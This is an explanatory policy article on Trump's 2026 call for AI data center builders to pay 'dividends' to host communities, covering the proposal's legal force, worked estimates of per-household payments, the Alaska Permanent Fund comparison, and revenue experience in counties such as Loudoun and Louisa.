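# Trump's proposal that data center builders pay dividends to host communities

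## What Trump proposed and what companies are obliged to do

In the fall of 2026, US President Donald Trump proposed that companies building large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) share their gains with the places that host them, through bonuses for teachers or a "dividend" for residents. Many American towns and counties were fighting such projects at the time, and Trump offered the payments as a way to win them over. He named no amount, source of funds or mechanism. Large technology companies signed two documents at the White House that year, one on the safety of AI models and one on electricity costs, but the dividend proposal came from Trump's answers to reporters and a social media post.

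### Data centers and host communities

A data center is a building or campus of computers. The United States has thousands of them, and most draw their power from the national grid, according to CBS News. The very large ones at issue here train AI models and run them for users, which takes thousands of high-performance chips that run around the clock and need constant cooling. AI companies are building so many because bigger models take more computing to train and more users take more computing to serve. E&E News' *What to know about Trump’s AI deal* reports that the data firm Cleanview counts nearly 680 planned data centers in the country, some of which would need as much electricity as a small or mid-sized city. It also cites an estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute, a power industry research body, that data centers use 4 to 5 percent of US electricity today and could need 9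 to 17 percent by 2030.

The federal government decides on few of these projects. In most places the township, city or county decides, and its board or planning commission applies the zoning rules, holds hearings and votes on any rezoning or special permit. State agencies handle air and water permits, and state regulators oversee the utility that supplies the power. So the host community (the town, township or county where a data center stands, and the people who live there) can often delay or stop a project that the president wants. *Trump urges data centers to pay communities a ‘dividend’ for support* (Almazora, 2026) quotes Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of the data center builder Crusoe, who calls energy the permanent bottleneck but adds that permits and "working through local communities" take more and more effort.

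Much of the public money a host community gets from a data center comes from property tax, which local governments charge each year on the assessed value of land, buildings and, in many states, equipment. To attract a project, governments often grant a tax abatement, which reduces or waives taxes, usually for a set number of years. Abatements matter to the dividend idea because they leave a town with less money to pass on.

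Residents object to the electricity, water and land that data centers use, their noise, and their effect on household bills. E&E News explains that new demand for power raises the price of turbines, copper and aluminum wire, steel towers and labor, which households pay for through utility rates. People near a data center in Southaven have complained of a mechanical hum that keeps them awake. Some business owners are unhappy too. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, has described firms in his district competing with technology giants for "the same electricians, the same components, the same land." A dividend check can offset a higher electricity bill, but it is less clear how it would help residents kept awake by noise.

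### Trump's change of position before the midterms

Trump at first defended data centers by arguing that they would bring prosperity, lower taxes and jobs, and that China would gain from the movement against them. *Trump tells US tech companies to power their own data centers* (Quasim, 2026) reports that he wrote on Truth Social in August 2026 that communities should oppose data centers only if they wanted to remain "backwards and poor." He also said that people protesting against the facilities were "making a mistake," according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

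This was awkward for Republicans facing midterm elections on November 3. According to *Trump's Desperate Data Center Pivot*, an article on the left-leaning site Talking Points Memo, they had spent months trying to change Trump's position. Vice President JD Vance suggested that the companies put power back into the grid. Senate Majority Leader John Thune told a South Dakota television station in September that companies should supply their own power everywhere, and should not go "where there isn't support for them at the local level." Thune's second point goes further than anything Trump proposed, then or later, because it would keep companies out of unwilling towns, while Trump would have companies pay those towns to win their support.

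Democrats also campaigned on the issue, including Abdul El-Sayed, James Talarico and Sherrod Brown. In September, a group of Democratic senators that included Elizabeth Warren pressed Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet to disclose the federal tax deductions they had claimed for AI and data center development. New York went furthest, becoming in July the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers, which halted construction for one year. Quasim notes that leaders of both parties came under pressure to reconsider their support for big projects.

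### The remarks of September 29

On Tuesday, September 29, Trump met about 40 technology leaders for lunch at the White House, then took questions on the driveway for about half an hour with chief executives lined up behind him. When asked whether his support for data centers could hurt Republicans in November, he said the companies would work to make communities "happy" about construction, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. On the driveway, he promised "massive contributions to communities" from what he called very rich and very smart companies.

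Prokerala's *Trump pitches dividends from AI data centres* (2026), a September 30 story by the Indian news agency IANS, gives the fullest account of what those contributions might be. Trump said the companies would form partnerships with the communities where they build and would be "very generous to them, both financially and otherwise." He thought they would help with schools, teachers and teachers' pay. Later in the session he said people would benefit directly, whether as teachers who get a bonus or as residents who get a dividend. He explained his choice of word by saying "you could call it a dividend because the dividend sounds right."

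He also argued that data centers could generate tax revenue, raise local incomes and increase property values, and he again brought up competition with China. "Frankly, I want them built in America," he said. He warned that if the country was not smart, other countries would get the data centers and the fortune that came with them.

These claims are in some tension, because a town that already gets more tax revenue, higher incomes and more valuable houses from a data center should not need much extra persuasion. Both could still be true, since the gains may come slowly, or reach the county treasury but not the families living next to the site. A dividend would then make a diffuse benefit visible. Trump did not make this argument explicitly, though, and the case for a dividend is quite different depending on whether it distributes an existing surplus or compensates for a loss.

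### The comments of October 20 and 21

Trump raised the subject again three weeks later, on October 20, when he told reporters that residents or local teachers could receive a payout, according to a Newsweek report cited in The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026). Early the next day, less than two weeks before the election, he posted about it on Truth Social.

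News outlets disagree on whether Trump published one post or two. Almazora describes separate statements on power and payments. Talking Points Memo prints them as a single text, with power first, and is probably right because it quotes the passage at length. The order and wording matter because Trump used different verbs for the two demands.

Trump wrote that new and large data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" and to give or sell any excess to the local community or the grid. He expected this to prevent increases in electricity prices and said there could even be "a substantial decrease." He added "Other elements likewise!" without saying which elements he meant. He also wrote that if companies want their data centers to be popular, they should pay the community, "and/or individuals within the community," a dividend. He said he had watched the process closely and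 had seen data centers that were highly unpopular in an area become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck." He ended the post with a call to make deals and get the data centers built.

The word "mandated" applies to generating electricity. The dividend is advice about how to become popular, which companies may ignore. Reuters read it this way in a story that ran as The Express Tribune's *Trump says companies should pay 'dividend' to communities* (2026). Talking Points Memo wrote that Trump had ordered companies both to generate power and to pay dividends, but the text does not really support that.

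Trump offered little evidence for the advice and named no town where a payment had changed public opinion. *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side* (Collins, 2026) gives a counterexample, an earlier offer of $10,000 that residents had called a bribe. Still, the post marks a change from August, when Trump told opponents that they were wrong about their own interests. He was now telling companies to pay to overcome opposition.

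Some in the industry sounded receptive. Marc Boroditsky, chief revenue officer of the AI infrastructure company Nebius, told CNBC that the idea was "not crazy" and that his company was, "in principle," discussing investment in communities. Amazon and Meta had recently pledged at least $1 billion each for communities that host their data centers. Two other plans to share the proceeds of AI appeared within days of Trump's post, but as The Express Tribune describes them, neither depends on living near a data center. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, committed 5 percent of its shares to a fund for the "public good," and Elon Musk pledged one share of SpaceX to every child in America.

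### What Trump left open

Trump announced no formal program or funding requirement in September, as Prokerala notes. In October, he again gave no details on how much companies should pay in dividends, or how they should fund and distribute them.

The most obvious gap in Trump's proposal is the amount companies would pay. He did not say whether they would pay a share of profits, as the word "dividend" suggests, or a fixed sum, which is more natural for a teacher's bonus. He also did not say whether the payment should depend on the size of the data center, the number of people nearby or the harm they suffer. These measures would give very different figures for the same site.

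"Companies" is also vague, because several firms often share one project. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, Crusoe develops the site, Oracle leases it and OpenAI uses the computers. Each could plausibly argue that the others should pay. The cost would fall on businesses that already borrow heavily. Almazora reports that data center stocks fell under pressure in the week of the post over the industry's financial health, and that a dividend would add to what operators must finance. "Dividend" could also describe an arrangement in which the company pays only its ordinary taxes and the town gives part of that revenue to residents, so that the dividend and the school budget would draw on the same money.

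Trump has variously said that the dividends would go to schools, teachers, residents, the community as a whole, or some mix of these. This range makes it easy for companies to claim that they comply. Boroditsky told CNBC that builders already offer dividends by investing in education, job development and economic development. By that definition, many companies could say they comply today, though people who expect a check would disagree.

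Trump did not say which residents should be paid. If eligibility followed county lines, a household close enough to hear a data center's cooling fans could get nothing because it is just across the line, while a family thirty miles away in the data center's county would be paid. He also did not say whether renters, children or people who move in after the announcement would qualify, or whether data centers already in operation should pay.

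Trump's remarks don't give a timetable either, so companies could pay once, at the groundbreaking, or every year that the data center runs. He also didn't specify whether they would pay whatever happens or only if the project is approved or built. His phrase about a financial deal points toward a conditional payment, the kind that people are most likely to call a bribe. He attached no penalty for a company that pays nothing.

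### What the White House Accord covers

Six technology executives who came to lunch on September 29 signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The one-page pact is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta.

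Its terms, detailed in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), consist of four layers of controls on AI models. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess the same thing. An independent committee of the board of directors is to oversee the whole arrangement. None of the four layers concerns host communities, schools, taxes or electricity. Trump said that the executives had discussed community concerns over lunch, and they may well have, but the generosity he described afterward was his prediction about them and is not in the terms they signed.

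The Accord would be weak even if it had a clause on communities. When a reporter asked whether it was binding in any way, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding, yeah," according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. TechSpot adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The Accord mentions future "laws or regulations," which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets as leaving room for tougher federal rules on AI if they prove necessary. Those rules would concern model safety, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation even in that area.

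### The electricity pledge

The other document concerns host communities more directly but addresses only one of their complaints. In February 2026 Trump said that major technology companies must build their own power plants for their data centers, to protect consumers from rising electricity bills. In March the companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*, a short item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX, lists the seven signatories as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and describes the pledge as non-binding. Trump acknowledged that one of its purposes was public relations, saying that data centers "need some PR help."

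The signatories agreed to pay for the power that their AI data centers need, so that the cost would not fall on other customers. According to the White House fact sheet, they will pay "for all power delivery infrastructure upgrades required for their data centers." E&E News observes that the fact sheet does not specify how much of the grid this covers. A substation that serves a single data center would clearly count, but "required for" could mean a large or small share of the cost of a long transmission line that a utility builds partly for a data center and partly for other customers. The White House announcement *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) quotes Matt Garman, head of Amazon Web Services, calling the commitments "an important baseline."

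These terms aim to keep a cost off residents' bills but don't pay residents anything, so a household whose rates stay flat because of the pledge is no better off than if the data center had never come. The two White House documents have different signatories. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle signed the pledge but not the Accord, while Anthropic and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not on the pledge's list. Crusoe and Nebius, which build and run data centers for others, are on neither list.

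### The legal force of the "mandate"

Trump's October statement on power sounds much stronger than the pledge. A company can keep a promise to cover costs by buying electricity from the grid, as most data centers do, and paying in full for the upgrades. A requirement that each new data center generate its own electricity would rule that out.

Companies probably have no such duty. Trump cited no executive order or statute when he wrote that data centers "are mandated by me," and a social media post does not create an obligation for private companies. A president's power to command them has to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) when it struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Federal law also leaves power plants and retail electricity rates largely to the states. The executive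 order Trump signed on the day of the September lunch dealt with terminology, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an instruction to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence."

The administration can press companies without a new law. It can publicly shame them and offer or withhold things they want, such as access to federal land or fast federal permits. Congress could add pressure by attaching conditions to the tax deductions that the Democratic senators asked about. Trump did not link the power mandate or the dividend to any of these measures.

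Senator Jon Husted, a Republican in a close race against Brown in Ohio, pushed a bill called the Ratepayer Protection Act but failed to get the help he needed from Senate Democrats to pass it. The bill shares its name with the March pledge but is separate from it. It would have directed state utility regulators to consider, but not required them to adopt, new standards under which large technology companies cover the electricity costs and grid upgrades of their data centers. Congress took the same approach in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which gave state regulators a list of standards to examine and left them free to reject each one. Husted's bill, as Talking Points Memo describes it, dealt with electricity costs, so passing it would not have brought a dividend any closer. In August, administration officials were also trying to persuade technology and utility companies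 to sign a pledge against electricity price increases caused by AI, which suggests that they did not think the March pledge had settled the matter.

A dividend could still become binding through state or local action. A company can sign a community benefit agreement with a town, promising money or services in connection with a project, and a court can enforce it like other contracts. A state legislature could also require payments by statute. A town's authority to demand cash in return for a permit is less certain. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court held that when a government asks for money as a condition of a land-use permit, the demand must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportionate to them. Money for a road that construction trucks will wear out passes that test fairly easily. An equal check for every resident, set as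 a share of the company's profits, would be much harder to defend, so most host communities would have to bargain for a dividend.

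## Calculations of what a dividend could pay

The size of a dividend depends on where the money comes from. A company could share its profit or pay a fee negotiated for the site, or the county could pass on part of the property tax it collects from the data center. Almazora reported in October that Trump wanted operators to pay. The best-developed proposal, which a bitcoin think tank published almost three weeks before Trump took up the idea, would have counties pay from their tax revenue.

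### Who would bear the cost

The company's shareholders would bear the cost of a profit share, at least until the company raised its prices. A profit share is also the hardest payment to calculate. A data center rarely earns a profit of its own, because it is one expense among many for a company that sells AI services around the world. On a shared campus, contracts between the firms determine which of them shows a profit. An AI company that loses money would owe nothing.

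Governments could avoid this problem by taxing something easier to measure. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists taxes on a data center's gross receipts or electricity and a fee on the facility itself, as well as a windfall profits tax. If these taxes were federal, a host community would get the money only if Congress sent it there. The same is true of Senator Ron Wyden's plan in an August white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), which would raise new revenue from data center companies, partly by removing investment incentives from the federal tax code.

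A negotiated fee is simpler. Under a community benefit agreement, the company owes the agreed sum whether or not the site makes money, so the cost falls on the company or, through the rent, on its tenants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, collects and analyzes such agreements. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* cites advice from Columbia University's Sabin Center, written for clean energy projects, that communities can benefit from direct payments or a community fund. Brookings also warns that some data center contracts hide their terms on energy, water and cost-sharing from the public.

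The value of any fee to residents depends on the tax abatement that came with it. If a county waives $12 million a year in taxes and the company then promises residents $2 million a year, the waived taxes cover the whole payment and save the company another $10 million a year.

A dividend paid from surplus local tax revenue costs the company nothing beyond the tax it already owes, so the company can't credibly present it as an additional contribution. The cost falls on the people who would have benefited if the county had used the money another way, such as to repair roads or lower its tax rate.

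### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's proposal

*Surplus Tax Revenue from a Single Data Center Could Pay Every Household* (Bitcoin Policy Institute, 2026), a September 9 press release, announced a report estimating that rural counties that host AI data centers could pay every household $4,500 to $8,900 a year without raising taxes. Fox News covered the report the same day in *Proposal would pay homeowners 'data center dividends' to counter growing backlash* (Nomani, 2026).

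Sam Lyman, the institute's head of research, explained the idea in Heatmap News' *The Case for a Data Center Dividend* (2026). The county would first set aside money for schools, public safety and infrastructure, then distribute the rest. Lyman expects counties to have "tens of millions of dollars left over." He addressed the report to county commissioners of both parties who face a backlash against data centers. In Lyman's account the county pays the dividend, although Heatmap News introduces the proposal as cash from "data center projects," which suggests the money comes from companies.

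The Bitcoin Policy Institute is a Washington think tank that began with cryptocurrency. In *BPI Endorses Bitcoin For America Act and Unveils Bitcoin Tax Payment Model* (2025), it backed a bill that would write a national bitcoin reserve into law and let Americans pay federal taxes in bitcoin. It has since begun to advocate for data centers. In a report on foreign influence, it argued that money from foreign billionaires supports groups campaigning against data centers, and that the country must choose between American and Chinese AI. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, examined claims of Chinese influence on the backlash, including the institute's, and found the evidence "pretty weak." The institute wants data centers built, so its dividend estimate is worth checking against other figures.

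In a county of 5,000 households, checks of $4,500 to $8,900 per household would require $22.5 million to $44.5 million a year, after the county had paid for everything else. That fits Lyman's "tens of millions." In a county of 50,000 households, the same checks would require $225 million to $445 million. Prince William County, Virginia, has one of the largest clusters of data centers in the world, and its *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025) puts the county's tax revenue from all of them at $293.7 million. The institute's range can only apply to a place with few people and a very large data center.

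A projection from NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, supports the same conclusion. NetChoice estimates that one 400-megawatt data center in Kentucky would bring in $290 million to $435 million in local taxes over two years of construction and ten of operation. Schools would get $167 million to $222 million of that. If the rest all arrived during the ten operating years and the county spent none of it on services, there would be about $12 million to $21 million a year, or roughly $2,500 to $4,300 for each of 5,000 households. Even with these generous assumptions, the result is below the bottom of the institute's range.

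A bigger site or a smaller county could close the gap. Companies are planning campuses of a gigawatt or more, and hundreds of American counties have fewer than 5,000 households. So $8,900 is possible in some places, but most host communities should expect far less.

The report shows that the idea was circulating before Trump's remarks of September 29, but not that he got it there. Others had used the word "dividend" even earlier. In January, a commissioner in DeKalb County, Georgia, proposed an "AI Tech Dividend Fund" that would take half of the county's data center tax revenue for "resident equity" and environmental restoration, according to Georgia CEO's *DeKalb Considers Creating a Fund for Data Center Revenue* (2026).

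### The comparison with Alaska

Lyman says his proposal applies the logic of the Alaska Permanent Fund to rural counties. Alaska owns the land under its largest oil fields, and the companies that pump the oil pay the state a royalty, which is the owner's share of what they extract. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of royalties and related mineral income into a permanent fund. The state may not spend the principal. It invests the money in stocks, bonds, real estate and other assets, and pays residents a yearly dividend from the earnings.

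Alaska paid the first dividend from its Permanent Fund, $1,000 a person, in 1982. For decades the state followed a formula that paid out roughly half of the fund's average earnings over five years. Since 2016, governors and legislators have set the amount in the budget, usually well below what the formula would give. Most of the money the state draws from the fund now pays for government services. In 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident, and the dividend was again $1,000.

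The institute's proposal resembles Alaska's system mainly in its last step, when residents get a check. Alaska sells a resource that the public owns. A county taxes equipment that a private company owns, so residents have no claim to the money as owners, only whatever claim they have on the county budget. Alaska also saves money before it pays dividends, while the county in Lyman's account would distribute whatever was left after covering its other needs. Alaskans created their fund because the oil would eventually run out. Servers lose value much faster than an oil field, so a county has a reason to save more of the money than Alaska does.

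Severance taxes may be a better comparison. Wyoming, North Dakota and Montana charge them on the extraction of oil, gas or coal, whether or not the company makes a profit. The newsletter polimetrics, in *What Do Communities Actually Get From a Data Center?*, argues that data centers extract something too, because they draw so much electricity. This argument is stronger for groundwater, which may take a long time to return, than for electricity, which the company buys, usually from a utility that the county does not own.

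North Dakota puts oil and gas taxes into a fund that pays for roads, bridges, tax relief and research into new industries. Cardinal News (2026), a Virginia news site, describes the fund in an article about *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, a February Brookings proposal on whether communities should use data center money in a similar way. A fund like this would give residents smaller benefits at first, but those benefits could last longer than the data center.

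### A worked example

An invented county shows which assumptions matter most. The yearly dividend per household is

D = (tV(1 − a) − C) / H

where t is the property tax rate, V is the taxable value of the data center, a is the share of the tax that the county has abated, C is the county's added cost of serving the data center, and H is the number of households. Suppose the data center has a taxable value of $2 billion, the tax rate is 1 percent, the added costs are $4 million a year and the county has 5,000 households. With no abatement, the county collects $20 million, has $16 million left after costs, and can pay each household $3,200.

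Now suppose the county abated 60 percent of the tax to attract the project. It collects $8 million but still spends $4 million, so the dividend falls to $800. The 60 percent abatement cuts the dividend by 75 percent because the added costs don't fall with the tax. At 80 percent, the tax just covers the costs and the dividend is zero. The dividend also depends on the number of households. If the county has 50,000 households and grants no abatement, each gets $320.

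With the original 5,000 households and no abatement, the institute's range would require a taxable value of about $2.7 billion to $4.9 billion. Taxable value can be well below a company's announced investment because many states tax only a fraction of market value. rickecon's *Introducing DataCenterAtlas.org* presents a tool that estimates the property tax from data centers of different sizes in a chosen county, which gives a starting figure for tV.

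The $4 million in added costs is probably high. NetChoice estimates that local tax revenue from data centers is 13 to 26 times the cost of serving them. At that ratio, the cost here would be about $0.8 million to $1.5 million, and the dividend would rise to between $3,700 and $3,850. A smaller example accompanies *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill, 2026), a draft paper that Luke Hill wrote as a summer intern at the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank. In AIER's simulation, *Data Centers & the Local Economy*, a campus adds $5.4 million a year in revenue and $0.4 million in service costs. The remaining $5 million would pay $1,000 to each of 5,000 households.

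Hill's main concern is the abatement. Over 30 years, his simulated county would keep $150 million with no abatement and $50 million with a 20-year abatement. The $50 million is slightly too high, because the simulation counts the exempt years as zero even though the county would still spend $0.4 million in each of them. A dividend during those 20 years would need another source of funding.

The tax rate in the formula can also overstate the dividend, because a county rarely keeps the whole property tax. The West Virginia State Treasurer's Office calculates that county commissions in rural areas get 40.5 percent of regular property taxes on average. Most of the rest goes to schools. If the invented county kept only that share, it would collect $8.1 million and could pay $820 per household, even with no abatement. A 2025 West Virginia law leaves host counties about 30 percent of the property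 tax on qualifying data centers and sends much of the rest to statewide uses such as income tax cuts.

State sales tax exemptions for data centers can also reduce local sales tax revenue. The AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* explains that these exemptions waive the local part of the tax along with the state part. In Pima County, Arizona, supervisors voted to lobby against their state's exemption.

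### What happens as servers lose value

The example so far covers a single year. Servers make up much of what a county taxes, and they do not hold their value for decades as land and buildings may. Only about half of the revenue that Prince William County reported came from real estate, and much of the rest came from computing equipment.

Suppose $500 million of the hypothetical data center is land and buildings that hold their value, and $1.5 billion is servers that lose a fifth of their original value every year. Suppose also that the company does not replace the servers, and that tax rates and costs stay the same.

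| Year | Taxable value | Dividend, no abatement | Dividend, 60% abatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 billion | $3,200 | $800 |
| 2 | $1.7 billion | $2,600 | $560 |
| 3 | $1.4 billion | $2,000 | $320 |
| 4 | $1.1 billion | $1,400 | $80 |
| 5 | $0.8 billion | $800 | $0 |
| 6 | $0.5 billion | $200 | $0 |

An operator that wants to stay competitive will probably install new chips before the old ones become worthless, and the taxable value will then jump. The new chips could even be worth more than the old ones were when new. But the company decides when to replace them, and the timing depends on the AI market, so the county cannot promise residents a steady check. The worst case for residents is a tax abatement that covers the early years, when the equipment is worth the most, and expires after most of that value is gone.

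The county could instead save the money, as Alaska does. Without an abatement, the surpluses in the table add up to $51 million over six years. If the county distributed them as they came in, each household would get $10,200 in total, and then the payments would nearly stop. If it invested the $51 million and spent 4 percent a year, each household would get about $400 a year, and the payments could continue long after the servers were gone. That is a realistic size for an Alaska-style dividend from this data center, and far below $4,500.

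### Checks, credits and bonuses

Lyman thinks cash is the most effective form of dividend. He also suggests credits on property taxes or utility bills, or an endowment for scholarships. A check is the easiest to notice and reaches renters as well as owners, but the county needs a list of eligible residents and has to police it. If the county pays per household, a person living alone gets as much as a family of six. Alaska instead pays each person, including children.

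Credits on electricity bills directly address one of the main complaints about data centers, and the utility already has a list of customers. However, the utility's territory may not match the county's borders, and tenants whose landlord pays the bill could miss out. A credit is also only useful up to the amount of the bill. The average American household pays somewhat less than $2,000 a year for electricity, so a credit could cover the full $800 dividend but not the $3,200 one.

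Property tax relief is simpler to run, because the county only has to send smaller bills. Effingham County, Georgia, where OpenAI plans a $20 billion data center, has already begun. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that commissioners approved their part of a plan to cut taxes by six mills, or $6 per $1,000 of assessed value, which would contribute to an estimated 40 percent cut for the average household. The relief arrives this year, although construction is not expected to start until 2028. A one-time land sale supports it for now, so a lasting cut will need the data center's taxes. Georgia assesses homes at 40 percent of market value, so six mills is worth $720 on a $300,000 house and twice that on a $600,000 one. Renters gain only if their landlords also get a tax cut and pass it on.

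Teacher bonuses cost much less because far fewer people get them. The invented county might employ 150 teachers. A $5,000 bonus for each would cost $750,000, or $150 per household, which is less than a twentieth of the $16 million surplus. A company could therefore satisfy Trump for a small fraction of the price by paying teachers instead of residents. Bonuses could help the schools keep staff, which benefits families with children, but a retired couple next to the site would get nothing directly.

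### Taxes, legal limits and school aid

Residents would probably owe federal income tax on a dividend. Income from any source is taxable unless an exclusion applies, and the exclusion for government welfare payments generally requires recipients to be in need. A federal appeals court held in *Greisen v. United States* (1987) that Alaska's dividends are taxable. A household in the 22 percent bracket would keep about $2,500 of a $3,200 check. Cash can also reduce benefits that depend on income, and Alaska runs a program that replaces some of the lost benefits. Teachers' bonuses would be taxed as wages. A lower property tax bill is not income, so homeowners who take the standard deduction would keep the full savings. The tax treatment of bill credits is less clear and could depend on whether the utility lowers its price or someone else pays part of the bill.

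Some counties may not be allowed to send residents checks. Many state constitutions have a gift clause, which bars governments from giving public money to private individuals without a public purpose. Harris County, Texas, planned to pay about 1,900 low-income residents $500 a month, but in 2024 the Texas Supreme Court relied on the state's gift clause to block the program while a lawsuit over it continued. A dividend paid to all residents regardless of need looks harder to defend. Virginia counties have only the powers that the state legislature grants them, so they would probably need a new state law to pay a dividend. A tax cut usually raises fewer of these problems, and a company that pays residents directly avoids the gift clause.

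A county would also have trouble favoring people who lived there before the data center came. Alaska originally planned to pay residents more for each year they had lived in the state, and the Supreme Court struck that plan down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982).

In most states, a data center that raises local property values also reduces state aid to schools. These states set a target for spending per pupil, subtract what the district can raise from its own property tax base, and pay the difference. Kentucky subtracts 30 cents for every $100 of assessed property, so $2 billion in new value could cost a district up to $6 million a year in aid. NetChoice's figures for Kentucky schools overstate the gain unless they already account for this loss. If the invented county had to cover a $6 million loss from its surplus, the $3,200 dividend would fall to $2,000.

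State rules for school aid vary widely. Virginia's formula counts the value of real estate but not of servers, so a district there can keep more of the equipment tax. Many states use property values from earlier years, so a district could lose aid because of what its servers were worth two years ago, just as the tax on them is shrinking. A school board that had promised permanent raises would then have to find the money elsewhere.

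## What data centers have brought to local budgets, schools and households

On September 29, Trump said that data centers could generate tax revenue, raise local incomes and increase property values. County budgets support the claim about tax revenue where officials have not waived the taxes. His claims about incomes and property values are harder to test because companies tend to build in places that are already growing.

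### The high-revenue case

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, claims the highest concentration of data centers in the world. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that the county expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them in 2026. That is almost $9,000 for each of its roughly 150,000 households, near the top of the Bitcoin Policy Institute's range. However, Loudoun's figure is revenue before any spending, while the institute estimated what a county has left after paying for schools and services.

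Data centers provide almost 40 percent of Loudoun County's tax revenue, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). Loudoun Coalition, a residents' group, gives a higher figure in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), which attributes 45 percent of local taxes and 69 percent of their latest increase to data centers. The share is so large partly because the county taxes computer equipment at $4.15 per $100 of value, about five times its rate on land and buildings.

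Homeowners have gained mainly through a lower tax rate, which Loudoun has cut by about 30 percent over the past decade. When the rate was $0.98 per $100, Buddy Rizer, the county's head of economic development, told the TV station WUSA9 that it would be about $1.43 without data centers. On a $600,000 house, that difference comes to $2,700 a year. But Rizer's job is to attract companies, and his estimate seems to assume that the county would have spent as much without the data centers.

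Tax bills can rise even when the rate falls. Loudoun's rate is now $0.805, but the average homeowner will pay about $141 more in 2026 because houses have gained value, the local newspaper Blue Ridge Leader reports. The county's supervisors cut the vehicle tax to make up for it.

Because servers lose value as they age, Loudoun has had to keep approving new data centers to maintain its revenue, and many residents want no more of them. One retired science teacher told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax if that would stop them. In 2023 the county created a fund to cover shortfalls in data center revenue. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* lists a $47.7 million contribution to the fund, which is less than 4 percent of what the county now expects to collect in a year. Alaska, by contrast, has to save at least 25 percent of its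 mineral royalties.

Neighboring Prince William County projected $549.7 million from data centers for fiscal 2027, about 28 percent of its general fund tax revenue, according to Potomac Local (2026). That is almost double the $293.7 million it reported for 2024. Some of the growth comes from the county's higher tax rate on computer equipment, which rose from $2.15 per $100 to $3.70 in 2024 and then to $4.15. In the 2027 budget, supervisors raised it to $4.50 and lowered the rate on homes, as a supervisor explains in Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. A county bidding for its first data center has much less leverage than one where companies have already invested billions of dollars and can't easily leave over a tax increase.

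### A rural county and the effect of abatements

Louisa County, Virginia, has about 40,000 people and a recent set of large Amazon projects. It has used data center revenue to cut the rate of its personal property tax, which residents pay mostly on cars, by 15 percent, and has paid cash for about $30 million of capital projects, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*. Duane Adams, a county supervisor, hopes to add rebates on real estate taxes. He opposes cutting the real estate tax rate because the companies would benefit too, whereas a rebate could go to residents alone. Such a rebate would be close to a dividend, although renters would get nothing.

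Abilene, Texas, and the surrounding county, by contrast, agreed to waive 85 percent of their property taxes on the AI campus there for ten years. The campus is worth so much that the remaining 15 percent may well exceed the cost of serving it, but the city and county are giving up most of the revenue they could have collected over the decade.

Texas school districts cannot join abatements of this kind, so they keep more of the tax revenue. Trapnell's *How Data Centers Could Deliver $5 Billion Windfall for Texans by 2028* reports an estimate that data centers now operating in the state will pay $2.3 billion in local property taxes in 2027, about three-quarters of it to schools. A business group that promotes data centers commissioned the estimate. But Texas reduces state aid to districts as their tax base grows and takes money from the wealthiest ones, so much of the gain ends up in the state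 budget.

In Georgia, how schools fare depends heavily on the deal. Fayette County's superintendent expects new QTS data centers to bring schools about $40 million, according to Sullivan's (2026) opinion column, *Data Center Money a Windfall for Fayette Schools*. But a watchdog group calculates that tax breaks could cost the state's school districts hundreds of millions of dollars, Jacobson (2026) reports in *Georgia's building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools*.

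### Why states can lose while counties gain

Many states also exempt data centers from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Virginia's exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. In Policy Matters Ohio's *Why are Ohio kids paying for data centers?* (2026), the subsidy tracker Good Jobs First and an Ohio think tank calculate that Ohio's exemption cost almost as much in 2025. They say the money would have closed that year's gap in the state's school funding.

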